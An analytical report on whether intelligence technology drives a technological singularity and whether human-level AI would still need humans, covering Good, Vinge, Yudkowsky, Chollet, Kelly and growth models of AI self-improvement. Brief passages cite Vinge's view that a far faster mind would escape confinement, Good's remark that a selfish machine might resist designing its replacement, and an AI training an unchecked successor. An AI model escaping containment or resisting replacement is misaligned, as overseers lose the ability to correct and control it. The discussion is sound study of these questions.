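# Intelligence technology as the driver of a technological singularity, and whether human-level AI would still need humans to develop it

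## The claim, its history and its terms

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances so fast that past experience no longer helps to predict what follows. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1950s but have not agreed on what would cause a singularity. One of the older answers is intelligence-producing technology, meaning any technology that creates or increases intelligence in machines, people or groups of both.

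The reasoning behind that answer is that people invent technologies by thinking, so a technology that supplies more or better thinking speeds up invention in every field, including its own. Stronger steel, by contrast, improves bridges and machine tools but not the thinking of metallurgists. The first claim is therefore that intelligence-producing technologies are what would make technological progress accelerate itself. The second claim, which builds on the first, is that an AI system that matched human intelligence could direct its own further development, so humans would no longer have to manage it.

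The second claim is supposed to follow from the first because, if technology is a product of intelligence, anything as intelligent as today's AI developers can also develop AI. This assumes that intelligence is all the developers contribute. They also control the computers and the money, have hands, and have purposes that the system is there to serve. If any of this matters to the work, a machine could be as intelligent as its developers and still depend on them.

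Either claim could also be true without the other. If biology or better computer interfaces made people much cleverer before machines caught up, progress might accelerate itself with humans still central to it. If a human-level system took over its own development and each improvement was much harder than the last, progress would slow down even though humans were no longer involved.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

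The word "singularity" entered the discussion without reference to intelligent machines. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the accompanying changes in human life. In Ulam's paraphrase, humanity seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people know it could not go on.

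The remark is weak support for any claim about AI. Ulam gives it one sentence, does not date the conversation, and does not explain what drives the acceleration. The preceding sentence is about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might lose interest in abstract science. Ulam mentions von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata elsewhere in the obituary, but does not connect it with the singularity.

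In a 1951 text quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism, which he set out at least three times, with a different starting point each time.

The earliest version of the claim is the vaguest about what the machine must be able to do. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can have it design an even better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, in which all the problems of science and technology would pass to the machines and people would no longer have to work. He thought that whether the result was a Utopia or the extermination of humanity would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the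 important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, by which he meant one far faster than any before in any science, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". His guess for the date was 1978.

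Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. If machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, he thought the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred men and women, who might then find a way for machines to exceed that limit. The driver in his argument was therefore intelligence in general, and machines were only its most likely source. An editor of the volume added a sceptical note that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time, and that human scientists might keep an advantage where the clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

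The best-known version of the claim comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

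By definition, a machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual also beats everyone at designing machines. But the definition doesn't imply an explosion. The machine might design a better one, and that one a slightly better one, with the gains shrinking each time. Good's "unquestionably" obscures this gap in the argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers later tried to close with explicit premises in *The Singularity*.

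Good's proviso requires the machine to be willing to explain how to control it, rather than requiring humans to understand it well enough to work that out themselves. Without such docility, humans would have at least one more thing to invent, a way to control an uncooperative machine cleverer than they are. So even in the usual source for the idea of a last invention, humans still have work to do after they stop being the inventors. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, as did the earlier one, which suggests that he badly underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but this has little bearing on what would happen after one existed.

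A more important gap is that Good's argument starts from a machine that far surpasses humans, while the second claim starts from one that only matches them. A machine that matches its developers can, by definition, do what they do, but it brings no insight that they lack. Any speed-up has to come from running many copies, running them faster than a brain, or running them for less than the salaries they replace. All three are plausible for software, but "human-level" doesn't imply any of them.

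Good recognized the gap between matching human ability and surpassing it. Replying to an objection by B. V. Bowden, he granted that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical to build, but said that one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He therefore expected machines to surpass human ability soon after matching it. That may be right, but it is an estimate about engineering costs, and the second claim depends on it. Good's earlier versions start from a lower level of ability, since "good enough" specifies no level and a grown-up Newton would be one extraordinary human.

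Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the word to the mechanism. At a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that the cause of the coming change would be the creation, by technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
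- interfaces between computers and humans so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

He used the number of routes to support his case, because if one failed, the others would remain open. But the routes are not fully independent, since the first three all rely on better computer hardware, as he acknowledged. He expected the event within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

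Vinge supported the expected speed-up with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which has to try things out in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such simulations faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the animals. He read von Neumann's remark as a comment on ordinary progress, which omitted what Vinge considered essential, superhuman minds. Without them there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In his view, Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

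Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement requires. On his account, powerful computers are not enough, and a singularity depends on whether machines can take over the work of improving them.

### Three ideas that share a name

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several different theses. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and distinguished each school's core claim from a stronger one.

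He called one school Accelerating Change and named the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil among its advocates. Its core claim is that technological change leads to faster change, so people who expect about as much change in the future as in the past will underestimate it. The strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which a careful forecaster can use to date future developments. The entry on the subject at LessWrong, an online forum, lists as examples Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. According to the entry, Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. Intelligence technology has no special role in this view. All technology builds on earlier technology, and AI is one of the developments that the curves are supposed to predict.

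The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is about the limits of prediction. The school holds that all progress so far has come from human brains, and that the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong form of the thesis is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. For example, anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level. In this account intelligence technology does cause the break with the past, but the thesis is about what people can know of the future beyond it, and could be true even if progress were slow afterward.

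Only the Intelligence Explosion view, advocated by Good and Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence technology drives a self-accelerating process. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their extra ability to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

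Yudkowsky pointed out that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the year 2099 contradicts the other two schools by assuming that superhuman minds are predictable and would invent at the old pace. However, the texts don't fit neatly into these schools. Vinge's essay describes both an exponential runaway and an unknowable future, and Good declined to guess what principles later machines would use when ultraintelligent machines designed them all.

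The first claim belongs to the Intelligence Explosion school, which limits what counts as evidence for it. A century of steady exponential growth in computing would fit Accelerating Change, but it would not show whether intelligence has a special place among technologies.

### The vocabulary of self-improvement

Intelligence is the hardest of the terms to define. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopted Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used, meaning how well an agent can steer the world towards what it prefers, in many different domains, with a given amount of resources. Because the definition does not refer to humans, it applies easily to machines, but it also does not specify when a machine would equal a person.

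A human-level AI performs as well as capable humans on intellectual tasks in general. An expert-level AI researcher is a system that does so only in AI research. The second claim is about human-level AI, but an expert-level AI researcher might be enough to make it true, since the results of AI research can be used to improve the system itself. Intelligence amplification means raising the effective intelligence of humans, by biological means or with tools. Vinge thought it was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

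AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do in place of people. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Because the definition only requires AI systems to help, it already covers a laboratory in which people do most of the work and AI does a little. The presence of recursive self-improvement therefore establishes little on its own.

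An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI's own contribution to it. Progress need not become infinite. A mathematical singularity can be a point where a quantity becomes infinite, but Vinge (2005) explained in a later talk that he had borrowed the word for a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The term covers both slow and fast transitions. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition lasts years and people may argue about when it began, from a hard takeoff, which could be over in less than 100 hours.

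Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter notion. It means progress whose growth rate keeps rising even though no outside input, such as human labour or computing power, increases. An explosion that depended on ever more chips from human-run factories would be an intelligence explosion but would not be self-sustaining. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, classifies explosions by which improvements AI must drive. A software intelligence explosion requires AI to improve only software, an AI-technology explosion requires it to improve chip design as well, and a full-stack explosion requires it to improve chip production too. Forethought expects AI to take over software improvement first, where the delay is the time needed to train a new model, and chip production probably last, where the delay is the time needed to build a factory.

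Three quantities describe how such a loop behaves. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of AI capability; if a new training method reaches last year's level with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Returns to research, written *r*, is the percentage by which the level of technology rises when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) rises by one percent. When AI systems do all the research and computing power stays fixed, a higher level of technology makes new research input accumulate faster, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Generation time is how long an AI system takes to produce the improved successor that starts the next round. A loop with a high *r* and a generation time of a year would look very different to a government from one with the same *r* and a generation time of a week.

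Research taste is skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. A system could excel at coding and mathematics but lack this skill, and so waste its computing power on uninformative experiments.

### Labour, direction and oversight

AI development could "need humans" in at least three different senses, and the second claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

Humans are needed *as labour* if a necessary task cannot be done without them. Suppose AI systems design a better chip, but only human technicians can install and repair the equipment that makes it. Progress then depends on the technicians, however good the AI systems are at design.

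Humans are needed *as directors* if progress would stall unless they chose goals, allocated resources and judged results. For example, AI systems in a laboratory might write all the code and run every experiment, yet keep refining a method that has stopped producing improvements until a human research lead moves the computing time elsewhere. This sense is closest to "manage" in the second claim.

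Humans are needed *as overseers* if the process would be unsafe or illegitimate without people who could check and stop it. An AI system might, unaided, train a successor that does better on every test of ability, without anyone having checked whether the successor still pursues the aims its owners intended. A person with the authority to halt the training does not speed it up and may slow it down.

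In 1959 Good expected that people would no longer have to work, so they would not be needed as labour. In 1965 he still gave them a role as overseers, through his proviso that the machine be docile. Vinge doubted that humans could fill that role. He argued that confinement was impractical, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find a way out.

The economist Patrick Francois starts from a world in which machines are better than humans at every task. He argues that an important kind of human work would remain, the "almost political task of managing the machines". The first difficulty he raises for such a society is who owns the machines, which is a question about authority that their superiority at every task would not settle.

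## Why the technology of intelligence is said to drive all other progress

The case for intelligence technology as the driver of progress rests on four premises:

- Intelligence produces new technology.
- Some technologies raise intelligence.
- People or machines can use their raised intelligence to raise it again.
- Other technologies leave the inventor's mind as it was.

The first three describe a feedback loop. Without the last, intelligence would not be special, because steel or electricity could start the same kind of loop.

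Good left open how much each round of the loop yields. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking a mind can do after using its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed.

He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled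 every tenth of a second. In a self-improving AI, the generation time would correspond to the late neutrons' delay.

Yudkowsky uses *k* to separate three possible futures, though he does not claim that minds behave like uranium. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 and harder problems take exponentially more computing power, so an AI soon gains almost nothing from another round of self-improvement. In "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AI raises the growth rate gradually without any single system mattering much. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, by rewriting its own software or renting computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

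There is some historical evidence for each. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength, which looks like a fizzle. But the later program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power, because programmers had found better algorithms. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers every investment in thinking. So someone can accept all four premises and still not know how strong the loop is.

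### Other loops that could drive progress

Better steel fits the fourth premise easily. But several other technologies help to produce their own successors, and some come close to doing what, according to the argument, only intelligence can do.

Computer chips are an obvious example of a technology that helps improve itself. Engineers can't lay out billions of transistors by hand, so they use design software, and better chips run better design software. This loop doesn't improve the engineers' own minds. Intel has had to pay for exponentially more hours of research to keep it going, although computing power has grown faster than the spending. Design software also blurs the line between intelligence technology and other technologies, because it takes over part of an engineer's thinking and is therefore a modest intelligence technology itself.

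Self-replicating machines, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s, could multiply without any intelligence. If each machine built a copy of itself every day, one machine would become about a thousand after ten days and a million after twenty. But every copy would have the same design, so the machines would not improve and their number would still take a day to double. Someone would still have to come up with the next invention.

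Population growth is a more serious rival to intelligence technology as the driver of progress. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that more people have more ideas, and that the resulting technology then feeds more people. He found that for most of history the human population grew faster the larger it was, as this loop would produce. So progress can accelerate itself without inventors becoming more intelligent. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and each round took about twenty years because children had to grow up first.

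Machines could restart that loop and run it much faster. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which firms run software copies of human minds, so that money buys skilled workers as quickly as it buys computers. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson concluded that such an economy would double in months. No worker in the model is cleverer than a human. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves out the largest gains, which would come from faster, bigger and better-designed minds. Hanson answered that leaving those gains out of a model did not mean calling them negligible. If Hanson's model is roughly right, machines that only match people could speed up progress a great deal through their numbers alone.

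Writing, printing and scientific institutions work through shared knowledge. Each generation starts from what earlier ones recorded and uses some of what it learns to improve how knowledge is recorded. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books that Europeans wrote rose faster than exponentially. But each reader's brain stays the same, and every child still has to start learning from nothing. Whether this process rivals intelligence technology as the driver of progress depends on how intelligence is defined. If a group can be intelligent, then writing is an intelligence-producing technology, as AI is. The claim that such technology drives progress then fits several thousand years of history, but it no longer singles out anything that is about to happen.

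Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which belongs to the Accelerating Change school, treats technology as a whole as the driver of progress and the trend as the only thing that stays fixed. Yudkowsky once asked him why his chart of computing power continued at the same rate after a thousand-dollar computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied, off the cuff, that superhuman machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect, because engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should produce a faster one. Minds that ran a million times faster than human ones would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be a strange coincidence if they still needed eighteen months to design the next chip.

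The history of these loops counts against the strictest form of the driver claim, that only intelligence technology makes progress accelerate. Economic growth sped up with farming and again with industry, while human brains hardly changed. Yudkowsky argues from the same history that nobody could use the gains from farming, science or computing to build a better brain, so once somebody can, progress should be faster than any on record. His conclusion follows only if brains were holding progress back, and the main evidence on that point comes from human evolution.

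### Brains, culture and the human advantage

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and only humans have landed on the Moon. A modest change in one organ accompanied an enormous change in what the species could do. Size was probably the smaller factor. Yudkowsky argues that if a scaled-up ancestral brain had been enough, human abilities would have evolved much sooner, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He attributes most of the difference to better "algorithms", meaning the way the brain processes information.

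He also has a more careful argument, based on energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy. If further thinking had little value, natural selection would have kept the amount of thinking constant and shrunk the brain to save food. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it required.

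That is decent evidence against sharply diminishing returns over the period, but it reveals little about how large the returns were. It also measures them in surviving offspring, which may have little to do with technology. The growth did not continue, either. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and Yudkowsky himself infers that selection for bigger brains has not been strong in recent evolutionary history.

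The timing of human progress is also hard to explain by brains alone. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and industry about 250. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains the long delay with the "collective brain". People copy one another, keep what works and hand down skills that no individual could have worked out alone. He points to European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well on inherited knowledge. Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a related distinction in *The intelligence explosion revisited* between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools.

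François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, used this reasoning to argue against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He held that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. In his view, most problem-solving ability lies in civilisation's shared tools. He argued that neither a person nor a superhuman AI could build a mind greater than its own. Civilisation as a whole builds such minds, he said, and it has long been improving itself at a roughly linear pace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's employer, quoted the essay at length and answered it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

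MIRI replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them reveal little about a mind of another design, just as the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets did not show that humans would fail too. On the pace of progress, MIRI pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy. But it broadly accepted that recent science has advanced steadily rather than accelerated, and attributed this to human bureaucracy, which it would not expect to slow a single unified machine. That explanation is a guess. If science has instead become harder, machines will face the same difficulty.

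MIRI's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many generations, so a single system can outdo a field's accumulated culture, at least in fields like Go. The complete rules of Go let a program play millions of games inside a computer and find out immediately who won each one, but medicine and engineering have no comparably complete rules.

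A second example is weaker than it looks. MIRI cites an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together as a sign that people combine their brainpower badly. Yudkowsky had already added a note to his 2013 paper saying that Kasparov could apparently read the other side's discussions during the game. Yudkowsky thought this weakened the evidence substantially, but the 2017 reply leaves it out.

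The human advantage may also have been a one-off. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold when language let them accumulate knowledge, and most later gains may have followed from that. A cleverer machine could not cross the same threshold again. Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees who could pass on all their knowledge would still never understand linear algebra, so progress needs capable brains as well as culture. He also doubts that people have exhausted the gains from sharing, because they need years of speech and schooling to pass on skills, whereas a program can copy a skill whole. He concedes that the step from no sharing to a little might be worth more than the step from a little to perfect sharing, and that growth records alone can't settle the matter.

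Culture evidently contributed much to human progress, but this is less of a problem for machines than Chollet suggests. An AI system does not have to rediscover what civilisation has already written down, because its developers can train it on that record, and many copies can share what one of them learns. The collective brain is a good objection to the idea that a single isolated mind could outthink the world, but a much weaker one when applied to a large population of machines that take part in the culture. Hanson's position in his debate with Yudkowsky is closer to this second picture, since he defended a speed-up of the whole economy, whereas Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead.

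### What thinking cannot hurry

Even a mind that can draw on all of human culture needs more than thought to make a discovery. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the neglect of this point "thinkism" in a post of that name on his blog, The Technium. He accepts that machines will probably become smarter than people, but he objects to stories in which such a machine works out protein folding in a few hours, orders custom proteins by email and has advanced nanotechnology within days.

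Kelly's reason is that nobody yet has the data such a machine would need. Reading every paper on biology won't reveal how cells age, because the decisive experiments have not been done, and they can go only as fast as living cells do. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation helps only partly, since somebody has to check the simulated cell against a real one, which grows at its own speed. Kelly added in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium, that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

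Kelly grants that AI would make science faster, so the disagreement is about how much. Yudkowsky agrees that particle physics and astronomy are limited by equipment. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be limited by telescope time. But he observes that most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep, and infers that most research is limited more by thinking than by instruments. That inference is somewhat too strong, because a closed laboratory also lacks people to do manual work such as pipetting, which faster thinking would not speed up.

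If instruments did become the bottleneck, Yudkowsky expects that people would invest in better ones. Building them would still take longer than rewriting software, which would slow growth without stopping it, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. He also presents an argument that if a superintelligence could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would soon follow.

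Part of that has since happened. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods do. Molecular nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold is not a superintelligence, so the argument remains untested. The system learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, so Kelly was right that the data had to come from experiments. But Yudkowsky was also right that a machine could get far more out of existing data than people had.

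Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the dispute in economic terms in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Just as economists ask how much output rises when a firm adds one more worker, he asks how much a task gains from more intelligence and what limits the gain. The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some problems, constraints that come from people (laws, for example) and the laws of physics. He thinks intelligence can find ways around many of these over time. He forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is a speed-up of about ten times, although he expects the machines themselves to think much faster than that.

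Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and four of those years are spent on thinking, such as choosing a target in the body, designing molecules and interpreting results. The other six are spent waiting for experiments on cell cultures, animals and finally patients, whom doctors must follow for three years to learn whether the drug prevents deaths.

| Speed of thought | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | Total |
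|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 10 times faster | 5 months | 6 years | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.5 days | 6 years | 6 years |

Thinking ten times faster provides most of the possible time savings, and a further hundredfold increase in speed saves less than five months. Even if thinking took no time, the drug would still take at least six years to reach patients.

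Better thinking can achieve more than faster thinking. Suppose nine out of ten candidate drugs fail in trials. Better judgement about which candidates to test might reduce that to one in two, so that finding a working drug took two attempts on average instead of ten. This would save decades if a firm tested its candidates one after another, but mainly money and patients' time if it tested them all at once. More effective drugs also need smaller trials. If a drug's effect is twice as large, detecting it takes about a quarter as many patients, so doctors can finish recruiting sooner. Amodei similarly blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work.

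A clever scientist might also discover a substance in the blood that shows after six months whether the drug will prevent deaths. The final trial would then take six months instead of three years, and the total wait would fall from six years to three and a half. But before anyone could trust the blood test, researchers would have to follow patients for the full three years and compare the results. They would need to do this only once, not for every new drug that relied on the test. Still, however intelligent researchers are, they cannot directly observe the three-year effects of a new kind of treatment in less than three years.

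How much a field gains from intelligence technology therefore depends on how much of its work is waiting. Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at one extreme, because almost nothing limits it except the speed of the mathematicians' thoughts. For AI research itself, MIRI guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster, without faster computers, might make progress 50 times faster. That would mean faster thought can't shorten only about 2% of the time AI research now takes, compared with 60% for the drug. MIRI gave no measurements for this guess. If the true share were 20%, the same researchers would make progress only about 5 times faster.

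## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

A feedback loop makes progress accelerate only if each discovery speeds up the search by more than it makes the next one harder to find. Much of the theory since Good has been an attempt to compare these two effects.

*Superintelligence 6*, a discussion post about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sets out his model of how fast a system's intelligence changes. The rate equals optimisation power, which is the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. At first the developers supply the effort, but the system supplies more of it as it gets better. Bostrom calls the point beyond which the system contributes more than everyone else the crossover.

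After the crossover, different hands do the work, but progress may or may not speed up. Suppose effort is then proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows by the same percentage each year. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the increases in effort and recalcitrance cancel out, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling of intelligence takes half as long as the one before.

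Bostrom gave a reason to take the most explosive case seriously. If constant effort had doubled the power of AI systems every 18 months, recalcitrance must have been falling in inverse proportion to that power. If a system then took over from its developers, starting at their level of effort, its intelligence would double after 13 months and again 6.5 months later, and the equation would reach infinity after 26 months.

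Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such conclusions rest on growth assumptions with too little support. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks the 18-month doubling conflicts with the historical record. Over the past fifty years, hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has been rising. According to the post *Superintelligence 6*, the main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as spare hardware that a new system could quickly take over, are one-off gains that developers have probably already used up. The case for a fast takeoff would then have to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power.

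Thorstad is right that doubling a computer's speed doesn't double its intelligence. But whether the gains in intelligence have diminished depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess programs' ratings, for example, have risen roughly in a straight line. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and that the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Because neither scale is the correct one, recent models of self-improvement mostly use efficiency instead of intelligence, meaning how much AI work a given set of computers can do.

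### The growth equation

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which technology improves. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI it is the efficiency of the software, so if *A* doubles, the same computers do twice as much AI work.
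- *L* is research labour, meaning the researchers who are working to improve *A*.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. It is usually at most 1, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, the percentage growth that a fixed group of researchers can achieve halves each time *A* quadruples.

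With a fixed number of human researchers, *A* keeps rising but its growth rate falls. To keep the growth rate steady, society has to keep adding researchers.

AI changes this because better technology can supply more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let *C* be the computing power on which they run. Their labour is then *L* = *C* · *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

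dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays fixed and *A* doubles, the extra AI researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, so this report calls that exponent *p*. The two are always on the same side of 1.

Suppose *A* is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. If *β* = 0.5, then *λ* = 0.6 gives *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 1.1, while *λ* = 0.4 gives *r* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9. The table shows how many times larger *A* becomes in each case, with ordinary exponential growth (*p* = 1) for comparison.

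| Years | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| 6 | 158 | 729 | 47,000 |
| 8 | 548 | 6,561 | 1.5 billion |
| 9.1 | about 1,000 | about 22,000 | infinite |

For *p* above 1, the model diverges after 1/((*p* − 1) × *g*) years, where *g* is the starting annual growth rate. For a yearly tripling, *g* is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, so with *p* = 1.1 the model diverges after 1/(0.1 × 1.1), or about 9.1 years.

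No real technology becomes infinitely efficient, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He treats the divergence as a sign that some factor missing from the model must become dominant before that date. The equation could still describe a long stretch of growth before then.

A loop with *p* below 1 can also produce large gains. After 9.1 years at *p* = 0.9, software is 1,000 times as efficient as it was at the start and is still improving by a factor of about 1.7 a year, down from 3. "Fading" means the growth rate falls, not that progress stops.

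The three cases are also hard to tell apart early on. After a year, one is only about 7% above the exponential and another about 7% below it, a difference too small for anyone to measure reliably in AI software.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When technology grows steadily, the effect of adding researchers exactly cancels the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. Researchers can then estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input.

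*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find. Across a range of industries, products and firms, it found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

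This finding shows only that *β* is above zero, though it is often taken as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, which implies an *r* of about 5. That figure overstates *r* for a loop in which only labour grows, because the chip industry was also buying more and better equipment. Even so, ideas can become much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1.

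The same point is a reply to Thorstad, whose reasons for doubt include the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu modelled an economy in which AI can do most human work and the proceeds pay for more machines to run the AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, their model included the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, and growth still diverged. Growth diverged even when 1% more machines and AI workers alone raised output by only 0.68%, because better technology made up the rest.

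The think tank objects that this result relies on a few very large assumptions, including that new knowledge can fully offset the diminishing returns to machines and AI workers. So the reply only partly succeeds. It shows that diminishing returns don't rule out explosive growth, but Thorstad's complaint was that the case for such growth needs better evidence, which a model can't supply.

The most direct estimates for AI research itself come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. Their central estimates of *r* in three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three the 90% interval extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

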